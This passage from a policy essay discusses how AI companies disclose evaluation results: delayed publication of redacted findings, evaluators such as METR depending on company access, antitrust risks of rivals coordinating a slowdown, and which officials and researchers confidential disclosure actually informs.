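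One remedy is to delay publishing material instead of removing it permanently. Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers usually tell a company privately about a flaw, give it time to fix the flaw, and then inform the public. An AI company could likewise let an evaluator publish a redacted figure after six or twelve months. By then, rivals would gain less from it, and outsiders could check whether the evaluator had been right.

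Some figures may not need to stay secret even that long. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that METR's full report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. If he was right, the company removed those figures in November and published them in December. thezvi favours a stronger remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full report. Legislators could then read it without rivals necessarily seeing it, but Congress would have to keep it secret.

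### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Experts also worry that the companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings.

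METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses in its research. Its public criticism of Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, but publishing a finding that seriously damaged a company's business would be stronger evidence of its independence.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. Readers have no way to test that assumption with a voluntary report. A law can set a minimum that doesn't depend on a company's mood, and it can also reach companies that would never invite an evaluator in. Otherwise, the most cautious companies will reveal the most about themselves while the public learns least about the others.

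### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together may need to share their plans, but competition law makes this risky. American and European law prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately told each other when they would start their next training runs, a court might treat the exchange as evidence of such an agreement.

Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back a technology. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the carmakers, which held back a technology that protected people, AI companies would be holding back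 one that might endanger them, but they would still be competitors agreeing to limit technical development.

Reporting separately to an auditor carries much less legal risk than sharing information with rivals directly, provided the auditor doesn't pass one company's plans to another. Courts can treat messages sent through an intermediary as an agreement between the companies. The auditor could instead publish a limited result, such as whether each company had stayed below a capability limit. Governments could reduce the legal risk further by setting the limit themselves or passing an exemption for safety agreements.

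### Who would still be misled?

Confidential disclosure helps officials most. A regulator who has seen an internal model's test results won't write rules based on outdated models, and one who knows the model's training compute can tell which rules apply. But disclosure helps only the officials who receive it, and none of these four laws requires companies to report to the people in Washington who are most likely to decide whether the United States should race China.

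Rivals learn nothing from a file that only a regulator can read, so they may go on assuming the worst about one another. An auditor would have to publish at least some findings about progress, and do so often, for companies to pace themselves as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. METR's report provided such findings about Anthropic, but not every leading company has an equivalent report.

Independent safety researchers gain even less. Six METR employees can now study Anthropic's systems closely, whereas Kokotajlo wanted 10,000 outside researchers at each company. Other independent researchers still have to work with released models. CNA reports that even METR isn't allowed to see the model architecture. METR therefore might not be able to settle a dispute at Anthropic like the one over whether Astra uses recurrent depth, though European regulators could ask about the architecture of any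 model sold in Europe.
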